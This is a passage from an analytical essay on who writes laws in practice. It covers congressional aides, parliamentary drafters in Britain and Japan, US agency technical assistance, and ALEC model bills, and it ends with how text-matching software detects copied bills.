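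Justice Antonin Scalia accepted the result but refused to join that part of the reasoning. He was confident that few members of Congress had read the report, that very few of those had looked up the cases, and that none had formed a view on the point at issue. He wrote that a committee aide had added the citations, at best on his own initiative and at worst at a lobbyist's suggestion, and that their main purpose was to influence judges. He remarked on the "heady feeling" a young aide must have on seeing his citation become the law of the land.

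Scalia claimed that members did not know what the committee report said. In his 1997 book *A Matter of Interpretation*, he added the constitutional argument that Congress cannot let one committee fill in the binding details of a law, just as it cannot let a committee enact minor laws by itself. On that argument, it would not matter if every senator had read the report, because the House and Senate voted only on the bill.

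Defenders of the reports reply that staff also write the statutes, so if an aide's authorship discredits a report, it should discredit the statute too. Gluck and Bressman argue that staff are accountable for both. Cross and Gluck compare a member to a chief executive, who answers for what subordinates prepare. They add that members read summaries and other staff documents but almost never the statutory text, so a report may be closer than the text to what members thought they were approving. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a similar argument in 2018, writing that judges should not ignore reliable records of how members make laws.

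The survey supports each side in part. Respondents of both parties ranked legislative history, meaning committee reports and other records of a bill's passage, as the most important guide to a law's meaning after its text. They also described it as a way for members and staff to inform one another, which Scalia had played down. But more than 94% said it was meant to shape how agencies interpret unclear provisions, and nearly as many said the same of courts. So Scalia was right that staff write reports with judges in mind, although they think most about the agencies that will apply the law.

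The usual defence of staff is that they follow a member's instructions or risk dismissal. This does constrain them, since an aide who wants to rise in Congress or become a lobbyist needs a reputation for loyalty. But the threat works only if the member finds out what the aide has done. A senator on the committee could have had the three citations in the fee report removed, but only if he had noticed them and known what the cases said. Senators outside the committee have less power over its staff, most of whom the chair employs, even though the report may guide the interpretation of a law that the whole Senate passed.

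An ordinary member cannot dismiss legislative counsel, although the presiding officers of the two chambers choose the heads of the drafting offices. The defence that members can dismiss their drafters therefore applies least to the people who write most of the text. A narrow legal mandate, a professional code and having little to gain from any particular policy constrain these drafters instead. These constraints may well be a better safeguard than the fear of dismissal, but they depend on the aide who gives the instructions knowing what the member wants.

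### Aides with views of their own

Michael Malbin, who spent much of the 1970s doing fieldwork among congressional staff for *Unelected Representatives* (1980), doubted that aides simply pass on their members' wishes. According to the summary in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018), some of the aides he studied were effective stand-ins for their members and constituents. In many other cases, aides acted like entrepreneurs and shaped legislation on their own, without being accountable to voters.

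Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested whether senior aides know what their members' constituents want. In August 2016 they emailed the chiefs of staff and legislative directors of every House and Senate office, and 101 people in 91 offices replied, a response rate of 9.6%. The aides guessed what percentage of people in their state or district supported each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared the guesses with local estimates from large national polls, one of which had about 50,000 respondents. Even a poll that size includes few people per district, so they used a statistical model to estimate how different kinds of people answer and then adjusted for who lives in each place.

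The aides did badly on all five. Ninety-one per cent underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, so an aide who guessed 84% without knowing anything about her district would have been off by at most 11 points.

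More than 80% of the aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. In later interviews, they described how offices log every call, letter and email, and how aides count the messages for and against a bill. However, people who write to Congress are not a cross-section of the district, and organised groups encourage their members to write.

Aides guessed their constituents' views less accurately when their own views differed from those of their constituents, and when they had more contact with business and conservative groups. A close election made little consistent difference. In one survey experiment, aides judged letters from businesses more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people. Another experiment asked about campaign donations indirectly. Each aide reported how many statements on a list applied to them,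 without saying which ones. Some lists included an extra, embarrassing statement, that the aide had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave money to their member. The difference between the average counts for the two lists suggests that this was true of about 45% of aides. That estimate is rough, since the whole survey had only 101 respondents.

These results may not hold for the nine in ten who did not reply. Respondents were more likely to work for Democrats (54%) than senior staff overall (43%). Some of the error comes from the local estimates. For carbon dioxide limits, those estimates were accurate to within about seven points, but 72% of the aides who answered missed by more than that.

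These findings don't prove that the aides were disobeying anyone. Earlier research had found that state politicians also overestimate how conservative their constituents are, so an aide and his boss may have the same distorted picture of voters. The survey is more troubling for a member who wants to follow her district and relies on her staff to tell her what it thinks. She will approve their recommendation because she and her staff both believe it is what voters want.

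It also shows the limits of interviews with staff. The aides sincerely believed that their constituents guided them, but polling data showed how little they knew about those constituents. When a drafter says that he writes what his member wants, there are usually no comparable data to check his claim. Gluck, Bressman and Cross questioned staff, but nobody asked a member and her aide separately what a clause should do and compared their answers. An interviewee can describe his instructions and the times his boss overruled him. He can't say what she would have chosen if she had known there was a choice, and he won't remember arguing with her about a provision she never noticed. Even if few aides lose their jobs for exceeding instructions, that could mean either that they are loyal or that nobody catches them.

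Manning (2015) makes a related objection to using the drafting survey to find out what Congress intended. He regards the findings as illuminating but thinks they don't resolve the old doubt about whether hundreds of legislators who voted for a text for different reasons share any intention beyond the text itself.

In a 2016 study, Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan tracked congressional aides who moved between offices. They found that members who exchanged more senior staff behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict. If aides only carried out orders, their moves should not have that effect. But members may prefer to hire from colleagues whose politics they share in ways the available data do not capture, in which case the members were already alike before the aides moved.

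## Bills written by ministries and agencies

In most parliamentary democracies, civil servants write the laws, and legislators cannot dismiss them as members of Congress can dismiss their own aides. The party or coalition that controls parliament also forms the government. Ministers decide which bills to bring forward, and their departments prepare the text. Brudney (2017) argues in *Contextualizing Shadow Conversations* that such a government can be almost certain that parliament will enact its text as proposed. In the Australian state of New South Wales, a government office drafts everything that goes before the state parliament, including the opposition's bills, according to LSJ's *Keepers of the book*.

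### How a British bill comes about

Britain has had a central office for writing government bills since 1869. Prime Minister William Gladstone gave the job to Henry Thring, a barrister who had drafted for the Treasury and noticed how uneven other departments' bills were. Thring took his instructions for an Irish land bill at Gladstone's house, usually alone with him. Brecknell quotes Thring's recollection: "I never hesitated to tell him my mind."

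Today drafters take their instructions from departments. The Adoption and Children Act 2002, for example, began with a white paper in December 2000, a statement of the government's plans that promised new rights for adoptive families. The department preparing a bill sets up a bill team. According to the Civil Service's *Parliament, the legislative process and the secrets of good teamwork* (2015), a bill manager leads a small group of policy specialists and lawyers, who support ministers from the first work on the policy until the bill becomes law.

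Ministers want more bills than Parliament has time for, so departments must bid for a place in the government's programme. The Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, a cabinet committee, chooses among the bids, and other ministers must agree to the policy. The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a handbook for bill teams, covers both steps before it turns to drafting.

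Officials then write instructions for the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the government lawyers who specialise in drafting bills. The instructions explain what the bill should achieve and how it should treat awkward cases. For a complex bill they can run to hundreds of pages, according to Westminster Brief's *How Parliament makes laws*. Counsel write a draft and raise questions, and the two sides revise the draft for weeks or months. A British drafter who is unsure what "small business" means can ask a department that has worked on the subject for months, while a congressional drafter may have only an aide's bullet point to go on.

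Counsel also warn the government about constitutional problems. These warnings matter more than they would in the United States, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. According to *Our forgotten constitutional guardians*, an article based partly on interviews with drafters and senior House of Commons clerks, these two groups are the first and in some cases perhaps the last people to assess whether a bill is constitutional. They can only advise, and ministers decide whether to go ahead.

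Once the cabinet committee has cleared the bill, a minister introduces it in one of the two chambers. In the Commons, a committee of at least 16 MPs debates each clause. Parties hold seats on the committee in proportion to their strength in the House (TheyWorkForYou, *Adoption and Children Bill*, 2001), so a government with a Commons majority also has a majority on the committee. The House of Lords, where no party has a majority, also examines the bill. It can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them.

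No one in this process has a stronger duty to check the drafter's work than the officials who gave the instructions. The Queensland Government's *Drafting process*, which covers a similar system in Australia, requires the instructing official to read the draft carefully and test it against scenarios for unintended effects. This protects the government against a drafter who has misunderstood the policy. But the official can only compare the draft with the instructions, which he or a colleague probably wrote.

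### Asking the minister for a steer

Edward Page, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, studied how much of such instructions comes from ministers. He interviewed about 120 officials who had worked on some fifty sets of regulations, then about 150 middle-ranking officials, and then members of four bill teams. In *How Policy is Really Made* (2006), he reported that politicians generally had no clear idea of what they wanted. The officials who reformed the government's grant to local councils had little more to guide them than a wish for a "fairer" and more easily understandable system. These aims conflict because a formula that allows for every council's circumstances is hard to understand. Another official had to work out for himself what a white paper on a major public service should cover.

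Officials who needed guidance asked the minister for a "steer", an instruction the minister would not necessarily hold them to. They could ask only after doing enough work to reach a clear choice, which they might present as a set of options. Most of the people Page spoke to mentioned that some of the options could be straw men, which make the official's favourite look better. An official who does this has much of the power of the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, although a minister, unlike the voters in that model, can ask for another option.

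The choices that ministers leave to officials can decide whether a law works. A law that lets the state seize drug dealers' money has a large loophole if it exempts pensions or the family home. A law on dangerous dogs can be powerful or nearly useless, depending on how it defines a dangerous dog. Yet many officials complained that they could not get the minister to engage with an issue, especially a detailed or uncontroversial one.

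In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate knows more than his superior, but the officials Page studied often knew little. Of the 90 whose time in post he recorded, 44 had been there for a year or less, and only 32 of 104 had done similar work before. A superior told one official, who had never written regulations, to write them for a major government agency. He and his colleague Sue got help from a departmental solicitor and from Sue's uncle, who was an MP. Officials like these looked for clues to the government's wishes in speeches, newspapers and white papers. They had real authority mainly because the minister was not paying attention.

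Page found a different arrangement in Sweden, where a political appointee in each ministry saw even fairly junior officials every week. Swedish officials told him they did not have to guess what their superiors wanted. He had only just begun comparing Sweden with Britain, though, and did not claim that the British system was worse.

Officials sometimes supply the goal as well. Some of those who prepared the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 had worked in the field for a while and had developed ideas that the Labour Party later adopted in its 2001 manifesto. A voter who read the manifesto would have taken the policy for the party's own, which it was only in the sense that Labour's leaders had endorsed it.

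Page's earlier article on bill teams, *The civil servant as legislator* (2003), reports that they saw themselves as carrying out the priorities of the government and above all of their own minister. Page thought officials dominating ministers was less of a danger than ministers failing to notice or fully understand what officials were proposing in their name, even though ministers had the authority to change it and officials were eager to accommodate them. This rests on the officials' own accounts, and they may have overrated both their importance and their loyalty. But their complaint that ministers would not engage is more convincing than it would be from a minister's opponents, because the officials wanted to solve the problem.

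### What Parliament changes

Backbench MPs, who hold no government post, usually first see a bill after the government has finished it. Voting records suggest that they can then do little to change it, because governments rarely lose votes in the Commons and most amendments that ministers oppose fail. Meg Russell and Daniel Gover's *Legislation at Westminster* (2017) questioned this, drawing on more than 4,000 amendments to twelve government bills from 2005 to 2012 and interviews with over a hundred people involved.

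Nearly all the successful amendments came from the government. Russell and Gover traced the history of each one and found that most of those that changed policy responded to requests from members of Parliament. Typically an MP or a peer proposes an amendment, and the minister promises to look at the matter and asks the member to withdraw it. If ministers decide to give way, parliamentary counsel write a new version and the minister moves it at a later stage. The record then shows a failed amendment from the member and a successful one from the government, although the member got much of what she wanted.

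Members sometimes openly change a government bill. The government's adoption bill did not let unmarried couples adopt jointly. In May 2002 backbench MPs proposed allowing this, including for same-sex couples. Ministers let Labour MPs vote as they wished, and the Commons agreed to the change. The Lords removed it, but gave way when the Commons voted for it again.

Russell and Gover also argue that ministers leave things out of bills because they expect MPs or peers to object. This influence doesn't appear in the voting record and is harder to prove than a concession. The main evidence is what ministers and officials remember, and a minister who dropped an idea because he had come to dislike it may prefer to blame Parliament. Page (2017), in *Book Review*, recommended the study especially to people who, like him, thought they already knew how Parliament works.

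The concessions are good evidence that MPs and peers can change a text they did not write, and that the government does not always get its bills through as proposed. They are weaker evidence about clauses that no member questioned, and a department can easily give way on points it cares little about. Members also have to find a problem before they can seek a concession, often with help from a campaign group or a company that has read the bill more closely than they have.

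### Who rules in Japan

Japan's cabinet has submitted roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the laws that the Diet, the national parliament, has enacted since the Second World War. A bill usually starts in one division of a ministry. Its officials write the text, consult the industries it will affect and negotiate with other ministries. A ministry that objects can hold up the bill, because the cabinet decides by unanimous agreement.

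The draft also goes to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a small office whose reviewers are mostly officials on loan from the ministries. They check it line by line for imprecise wording and for conflicts with the constitution and existing laws. Under the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the time since 1955, officials have usually also had to get the support of the party's policy committees before the cabinet approves a bill. The most important legislators have often agreed to the bill in private before the Diet debates it.

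*MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), by the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson, is the best-known account of who has real authority in this system. In this history of the ministry that directed Japan's industrial policy, Johnson concluded that politicians reign while bureaucrats rule. Elite officials drafted virtually all laws, controlled the budget and came up with the main new policies. In his view, the politicians' job was to hold off interest groups so that officials could concentrate on economic growth.

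Mark Ramseyer and Frances Rosenbluth replied in *Japan's Political Marketplace* (1993) that officials write what the ruling party wants. The party can reject a bill, influence promotions and make it harder for an official to get a well-paid job after retirement. It also hears from constituents and businesses when a ministry does something they dislike. An ambitious official therefore works out what the party would accept before drafting a bill, so its leaders seldom need to overrule him. On this view, ministry bills pass easily because the party controls the ministries.

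Johnson's account predicts the same smooth record, so the useful cases are those where officials and politicians disagreed. The finance ministry wanted a broad tax on consumption in the 1970s. Prime Minister Masayoshi Ohira dropped the idea during the 1979 election campaign, and a sales tax bill failed in 1987 after voters and members of the ruling party turned against it. The Diet finally passed a consumption tax in December 1988. Junko Kato, in *The Problem of Bureaucratic Rationality* (1994), argues that the ministry succeeded largely because its officials shared their expertise with leading politicians and won them over.

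Neither theory fits this episode well. If the officials had ruled, they would not have needed ten years. But they did more than write what the party wanted, since the party twice backed away from the tax and officials kept bringing it back. They could persist because they stayed in the ministry while prime ministers came and went, and they needed only one cabinet willing to accept the political damage.

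In another dispute, politicians overcame the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. For decades it had advised that the constitution did not allow Japan to use force to defend an ally under attack. In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, who wanted to change this interpretation, broke with custom by appointing a diplomat from outside the Bureau as its head. The cabinet adopted a new interpretation in July 2014. This supports Ramseyer and Rosenbluth, because politicians had always had the power to appoint the Bureau's head. It does not show that earlier prime ministers agreed with the Bureau, since some may have thought that overruling it would be too damaging.

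### Agencies in Washington

An American president cannot introduce a bill or make his party vote for one, but executive departments have written federal laws since the country's early years. In the nineteenth century Congress asked the Treasury to draft the law that created the Department of the Interior (Walker 2016, *Legislating in the Shadows*). Edwin Witte, who directed the staff work for Franklin Roosevelt's social security plan, wrote in 1942 that departments had been behind nearly all social security legislation. He believed the same of most of the recent laws on farming, banking, housing and tax. He was describing work he had taken part in, so he knew the subject well but was not neutral.

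Congress has more staff now, but it still sometimes asks the executive to write a major bill. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis, began with a February 2009 meeting between President Obama and Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee. Sitaraman reports that Obama suggested the executive write the first draft because the subject was so complex, and that Frank was eager to accept. White House and Treasury staff wrote a white paper and then a bill. Frank took over the text and bargained with members and interest groups to get it passed, while executive officials stayed involved in the talks.

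Some laws are drafted by an agency together with the industry it regulates. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and in return the agency has promised to meet certain targets. The law authorizing the fees expires every few years. Before the 2012 renewal, the FDA met companies and other interested groups to agree on fees, targets and wording, and the health secretary sent Congress the result in January 2012. Congress could amend the draft, and it added provisions of its own. But if it had passed nothing, the agency would have lost the fees that pay for much of its work on new drugs, which strengthened the position of those who had written the draft.

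Agencies more commonly help with bills that start in Congress than write statutes themselves, according to ACUS, the federal body that commissioned Walker's research on the practice. A congressional aide sends the agency a draft, usually before any member has introduced it and often before the aide's own boss has seen it. Agency officials point out problems and may send back a marked-up text. People in Washington call this technical assistance, and both sides usually keep it confidential.

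Walker interviewed officials at some twenty agencies for more than sixty hours in all. They said that they answered almost every request for help, from either party, and had given technical help on nearly all the enacted bills that directly affected their agency. In his earlier survey of more than a hundred officials who write regulations, 78% said that their agency always or often gave technical help on the statutes it administers, and 59% said the same of help with policy. Shobe surveyed 54 agency staff for *Agencies as Legislators*, and 96% said that Congress always or often accepted their technical comments.

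Technical help easily turns into advice on policy. Every agency that answered Walker's follow-up survey agreed, at least somewhat, that congressional staff often really want to know what the agency thinks of the bill. The survey was tiny, and its percentages come in steps of ten, which suggests ten replies. But an official he interviewed gave a plausible reason. An aide can more easily persuade his boss to support a bill if he can say that the agency approves. The senator then relies on her aide, who is relying on the agency. Some aides are themselves agency employees. During the two-year Congress that began in 2013, more than 200 officials worked there on loan while their agencies went on paying them.

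The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, advises congressional aides on getting this help. Its *Checklist for Technical Assistance* (2026) suggests talking to agency officials before drafting a bill, since some officials prefer to explain the background and suggest the right approach at that stage. An aide who does this will probably get a more workable bill, but the agency will have had a say in the policy before there is a draft to compare with the final text.

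All these figures come from agencies, and Brudney's experience was different. He worked for a Senate subcommittee on labour from 1985 to 1992, mostly as its chief counsel under a Democratic chairman, while Republicans held the White House. He helped to draft and negotiate five major employment laws, including one that abolished mandatory retirement and one that made employers give notice of plant closings. He had very little contact with the Labor Department or the federal equal employment agency on these laws. He got help from legislative counsel, other Senate and House staff, unions, companies and civil rights groups.

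Brudney's evidence covers one contentious field a generation before Walker's study, and he concedes that officials may have advised Republican staff without his knowledge. He thinks committees differ too much for a general rule, and notes that the tax committees have historically worked closely with the Treasury. Shobe's survey gives him some support, since 52% of the agency staff said they often or always dealt differently with aides from the party opposed to the president. Brudney's and Walker's accounts are compatible if agencies comment on most bills but have much less influence when Congress is legislating against the president's wishes.

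### Drafters who will apply the law

Unlike a lobbyist, a government department answers to an elected politician, but that helps only if the politician knows what the department is doing. The ministers Page studied often did not. In the United States, the White House budget office normally has to approve an executive agency's own bills and its official views on other bills, but not its technical help. Agencies are supposed to tell the budget office about this help, but Walker found that they generally don't. One official told Shobe that when he wanted to comment on policy without going through layers of bureaucracy, he made a phone call. The president's appointees in an agency's legislative office usually take part in technical help, so some political control remains, but voters have almost no way of finding out that a clause came from the agency.

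The department will also have to apply the law, whereas a lobbyist's client is only subject to it. Officials told Walker and Shobe that they tried to improve even bills they disliked, because a bad bill might pass and they would have to administer it. Aides who did not know the existing law often frustrated them.

Several also told Walker that they wanted to preserve their agency's authority and "flexibility", and a few said one way was to make sure the text was broad. Suppose a bill requires an agency to inspect every meat plant twice a year. The agency tells the senator's aide that it has only enough inspectors for one visit a year, and suggests "at appropriate intervals" instead, which the meat companies' lobbyist might also have suggested. The new wording makes the law workable but removes the duty the senator wanted to impose. She could have kept the duty and voted for more inspectors,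 but only if her aide told her what the change meant.

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. This gave agencies a reason to prefer broad wording, since they could help write a vague clause and later decide what it meant. Walker did not want to make technical help public because he feared that Congress would stop asking for it early, when it is most useful. Instead, he suggested that courts defer less to agencies. Brudney doubted that technical help gave agencies much extra power. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* for other reasons in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though Congress can still give an agency the power to fill in details.

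British departments gain more from broad wording, because many Acts let ministers fill in the details by regulation. Officials write the regulations too, and in nearly all cases Parliament can only accept or reject them as a whole. An MP who lets a broad power through in a bill will therefore probably be unable to amend the rules the department later makes under it. The House of Commons did not reject any regulations in the forty years after 1979.

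## Model bills from ALEC and other outside groups

A company or campaign group can write one bill and offer it to all fifty American state legislatures, where many members need help. ALEC is the best-known source of these model bills, and Hertel-Fernandez quotes two legislators explaining why they valued it. Gene Whisnant, who served part-time in Oregon, said in 2012 that between sessions his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week. Lawrence Pratt of Virginia wrote in 1981 that nobody could read every word of more than 1,600 bills in a five-week session.

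### From task force to statehouse

Conservative activists and state legislators founded ALEC in 1973 to spread conservative policies among the states. By 2014 about 2,000 legislators belonged to it, most of them Republicans, along with several hundred companies. In 2019 a legislator paid $100 for a two-year membership, while most private members paid between $12,000 and $25,000 a year. A place on a task force, one of the committees that prepare model bills, cost private members another $5,000. That year *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published a two-year investigation of model bills.

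Each task force covers a subject, such as tax or education, and usually has one chair from a legislature and one from industry. Members meet in private, and ALEC discourages them from photographing drafts in case one leaks. A company's vote counts as much as a legislator's. A model bill that passes goes to ALEC's board, which is made up only of legislators and makes the final decision.

Bill Meierling, ALEC's chief marketing officer, told the reporters that only legislators can bring ideas for models to a task force, and that many models don't get past the board. Earlier evidence suggests a larger role for companies. According to Hertel-Fernandez, ALEC's director of policy said in 2010 that outsiders such as companies and lawyers wrote most of the bills. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that corporate members had sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators on a task force supported.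 These accounts are compatible if legislators bring in texts that company lawyers have written. The board's final say is limited because it never votes on drafts that companies have already blocked. In blocking drafts, companies have the same power as Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, who can hold back a proposal.

ALEC distributes finished model bills through its website, publications and meetings. It also does research for legislators and supplies expert witnesses for hearings on its bills. In the early 1990s it claimed to answer 100 to 200 research requests a month, often within hours. Companies pay into funds that cover legislators' travel to ALEC meetings, and they have sponsored baseball parties, cigar parties and wine tastings there. ALEC also subsidises childcare. Hertel-Fernandez found no sign that ALEC has spent money on elections since the 1980s, which makes it an unusually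 clear case of the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described.

A legislator then takes the model home and introduces it as the sponsor. Tommy Thompson, who later became governor of Wisconsin, recalled bringing ideas back from ALEC meetings, "disguis[ing] them a little bit" and declaring that they were his. Sometimes the legislature's employees find the text. Michael Watson, a Mississippi senator, told the reporters that he asks the legislature's attorneys to look for wording that other states have used. Arizona's House of Representatives spent $10,000 to send six of its staff to ALEC's 2017 meeting.

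Professional drafters do little to filter out such texts. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office told the Center for Public Integrity and its partners that his staff often copy from models, but that the legislator decides whether to use the result. In March 2017 the office of Robin Vos, Speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, sent the legislature's drafters a model bill on campus speech written by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, and asked them to draft it "as stated". A neutral drafter who gets such a request has no reason to ask who first chose the policy.

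ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act shows that a legislator can sponsor a bill and rely on others to explain it. The act makes people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, seek money from compensation trusts before they can sue a company. That can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Legislators in at least 32 states have introduced the bill since 2012, and 12 states have enacted it. Senator Jerry Sonnenberg introduced it in Colorado in 2017 and relied on "my experts" to explain it. One was Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired ALEC's task force on civil justice and whose firm defends companies. He has testified for ALEC's asbestos bills in at least 13 states.

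Sonnenberg later said that he had not known Behrens worked for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, and that someone who understood such issues better should carry the bill in future. Behrens said the bill protects companies that did nothing wrong, and that he has to be credible whoever he represents. Colorado's legislators rejected the bill in 2017 and 2018. One Democrat had asked Behrens why it needed such technical language, and called it "a gift to defendants". This colleague understood the bill well enough to object to it, even though its sponsor did not understand it well enough to control it.

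### Who uses model bills

Hertel-Fernandez tried to find out which legislators depend on this help. In an archive of tobacco-industry documents, he found an internal ALEC scorecard for 1995 that listed the model bills each state had enacted. ALEC claimed 231 enactments in 49 states; Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year. Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three.

He combined the scorecard with a survey from the same year, in which the political scientists John Carey, Richard Niemi and Lynda Powell asked state legislators how much time they spent on each of eight activities. He classed studying bills, developing them and building coalitions for them as policy work, and campaigning, helping individual constituents and arranging local projects as other work. For each state he divided the time spent on other work by the time spent on policy. He also used the legislators'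 answers about whether business or labour supported them more strongly, an index of how liberal the state's government was, and an index of legislative professionalism, which combines members' pay, the legislature's spending on its work and the length of its sessions.

His regression estimates how the expected number of enactments changes with one of these factors when the others stay the same. It predicts about 14 ALEC enactments in the state whose legislators spend the least time on policy, and about two in the state where they spend the most. These states are the extremes of a small sample, and the difference between them is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten if there were no real difference. The regression also predicts nearly three more enactments when legislators spend one standard deviation less time on policy,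 a more typical difference between states, and this result has stronger statistical support. Ideology also mattered, with eight enactments predicted for the most conservative state and three for the most liberal.

Hertel-Fernandez argues that a shortage of time and staff matters most where legislators are conservative. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures is eleven enactments in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. His evidence is weak. The regression multiplies effects together, so any factor makes a bigger difference where the starting number is higher. The term he added to test for a special effect in conservative states is much smaller than its standard error. The idea is still plausible, because a liberal legislator with no staff has little use for a bill she opposes.

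State averages can't show whether the legislators who are short of time are the ones who use model bills, so Hertel-Fernandez traced who sponsored ALEC bills among 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had written or sponsored at least one. ALEC models made up about 15% of a legislator's bills on average, but the median was only 3%, so a minority relied on them heavily. He could not measure each member's staff, so he counted committee leadership posts instead, because committee chairs usually get expert help. Members with no such post were predicted to use ALEC models for 17% of their bills, and members with three or more for 7%.

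A legislator's ideology predicted her use of ALEC models better than her party did, and about 36% of non-Republican members had sponsored one. Patrick Hope, a Democrat who co-chaired the progressive caucus in Virginia's legislature, gave one explanation in 2013. He said members of his caucus sometimes introduced ALEC bills because they had heard the bills were good for business and had no staff to tell them how workers might suffer.

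These are correlations from a single year. A state may have a part-time legislature because its voters distrust government, and the same distrust would make ALEC's proposals popular there. Hertel-Fernandez controlled for ideology when comparing states, but he measured it from the voting records of each state's members of Congress, which only roughly reflect the ideology of its legislature. Leadership posts may also measure experience more than staff. The scorecard was ALEC's own, though he checked its claims for the ten states and found matching laws for nearly all of them. A state that had enacted many models in 1994 might have had fewer left to enact in 1995. State totals for 1995 correlate at 0.43 with those for 2009 and only 0.21 with those for 2008, so which states used ALEC most changed a good deal over time.

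Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that he cannot tell from his figures whether the same legislators would have rejected the bills if they had had more staff. A conservative member with a large staff might have written much the same bill, in which case ALEC only saved her the work of drafting it.

### How to find a copied bill

ALEC's scorecards don't cover other groups, and they list only what ALEC chose to claim. Later researchers looked for copied text in the bills themselves. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, for example, uses nearly 1,000 leaked model bills and state legislation from 1995 to 2013. Nobody can do this by reading, because state legislatures consider about 70,000 bills a year, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*.

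That page introduces a program that a University of Chicago team built in 2015. Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues (2016) presented it to computer scientists in *The Legislative Influence Detector*. Its collection has more than 500,000 state bills and about 2,400 model bills. A user enters a bill and gets a list of possible matches, with the similar passages highlighted.

A thorough comparison is slow because a program must check every word of one text against every word of the other. Comparing two 2,000-word bills takes four million checks, and comparing one bill with 500,000 others of that length would take two trillion. The usual solution is to search quickly for documents that share distinctive words with the bill, then compare only those closely.

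To compare two documents closely, the Legislative Influence Detector uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches of DNA. The algorithm adds points for matching words, subtracts points for words that differ or appear in only one text, and finds the pair of passages with the highest total. Biologists call this local alignment because it ignores the rest of both documents.

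Suppose a model bill contains the words "a city may not limit home rentals", and a state bill reads "In this state a city may not in any way limit home rentals". A matching word earns 2 points, and a different or extra word costs 1. (The detector's actual scores may differ.)

| Words in the state bill | Effect | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| In this state | no match yet | 0 |
| a city may not | four matches, +8 | 8 |
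| in any way | three extra words, −3 | 5 |
| limit home rentals | three matches, +6 | 11 |

The best passage runs from "a city" to "rentals" and scores 11. If the sponsor had also changed "may" to "shall", the passage would still score 8, so a small edit does not hide the copy. An unrelated bill that shares only the words "may not" scores 4.

The program reaches these totals by filling in a grid, with the model's words along one side and the bill's along the other. The score in each cell is

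H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1}

H(i, j) is the highest score of any matching passage that ends at word i of the model and word j of the bill. The number s is 2 if those two words match and −1 if they differ. The last two terms allow the program to skip a word in either text. The zero lets it drop a bad match and start again, so the opening words "In this state" do not lower the score.

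The detector can find matching text but cannot explain it, so someone still has to investigate. The Arizona reporters Wyloge, Jarvis and Price ran the state's 2016 bills through it and found that a bill to make car manufacturers pay dealers more for warranty repairs shared identical passages with one from West Virginia. The sponsor told them that car dealers had brought him the bill. A spokesman for the manufacturers said that dealers from different states compare ideas for such bills through their national association.

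Some groups never publish their model bills. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, describes a program called LobbyBack that tries to recover such models by grouping bills that share text and reconstructing the version they seem to have in common. The researchers compared these groups with more than 1,800 known models and found matches for 360 of the models, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Legislators may not have used the other four-fifths, or may have rewritten them too thoroughly for the program to detect.

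### Ten thousand copies

The 2019 investigation applied text matching to bills nationwide. Its reporters obtained nearly a million bills, almost all from between 2010 and October 2018, and collected more than 2,100 model bills by searching websites and news reports and interviewing lobbyists and legislators. In the method published by the Center for Public Integrity, a program compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword such as "guns". It then looked for strings of at least six matching words, ignoring differences in word endings, and scored each pair out of 100 by the number and length of those strings. The reporters counted only pairs that scored 80 or more.

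Legislators introduced at least 10,000 near-copies of model bills, about one bill in a hundred, and more than 2,100 of these became law. ALEC's models accounted for nearly 2,900 of the introductions and more than 600 of the laws. The Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that gives states research and advice, accounted for over 4,300 introductions and 950 laws.

*Industry and conservative special interest groups run wild in Virginia* (Vakil, 2019) lists 1,151 enacted copies from industry, 811 from conservative groups and 142 from liberal ones. These add up to 2,104, about the same as the full count of "more than 2,100" laws, which is hard to reconcile with the 950 attributed to the council, a nonpartisan body. Either the reporters classified many of the council's models under one of the three labels, or they left them out of the total. If they put them under industry, that category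 would include many laws that no company wrote, so the breakdown is weaker evidence of corporate power than the totals suggest.

Copies also seem to become law more often than other bills. The Star Tribune found that more than 11% of the copies introduced in Minnesota between 2011 and 2018 became law, compared with about 3% of all bills. This does not show that the ready-made text helped, because groups may choose bills and states where they expect to win, and they lobby for a bill after a legislator introduces it. Some of the successful copies were also budget bills, which a legislature has to pass in some form.

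### What matching misses and overcounts

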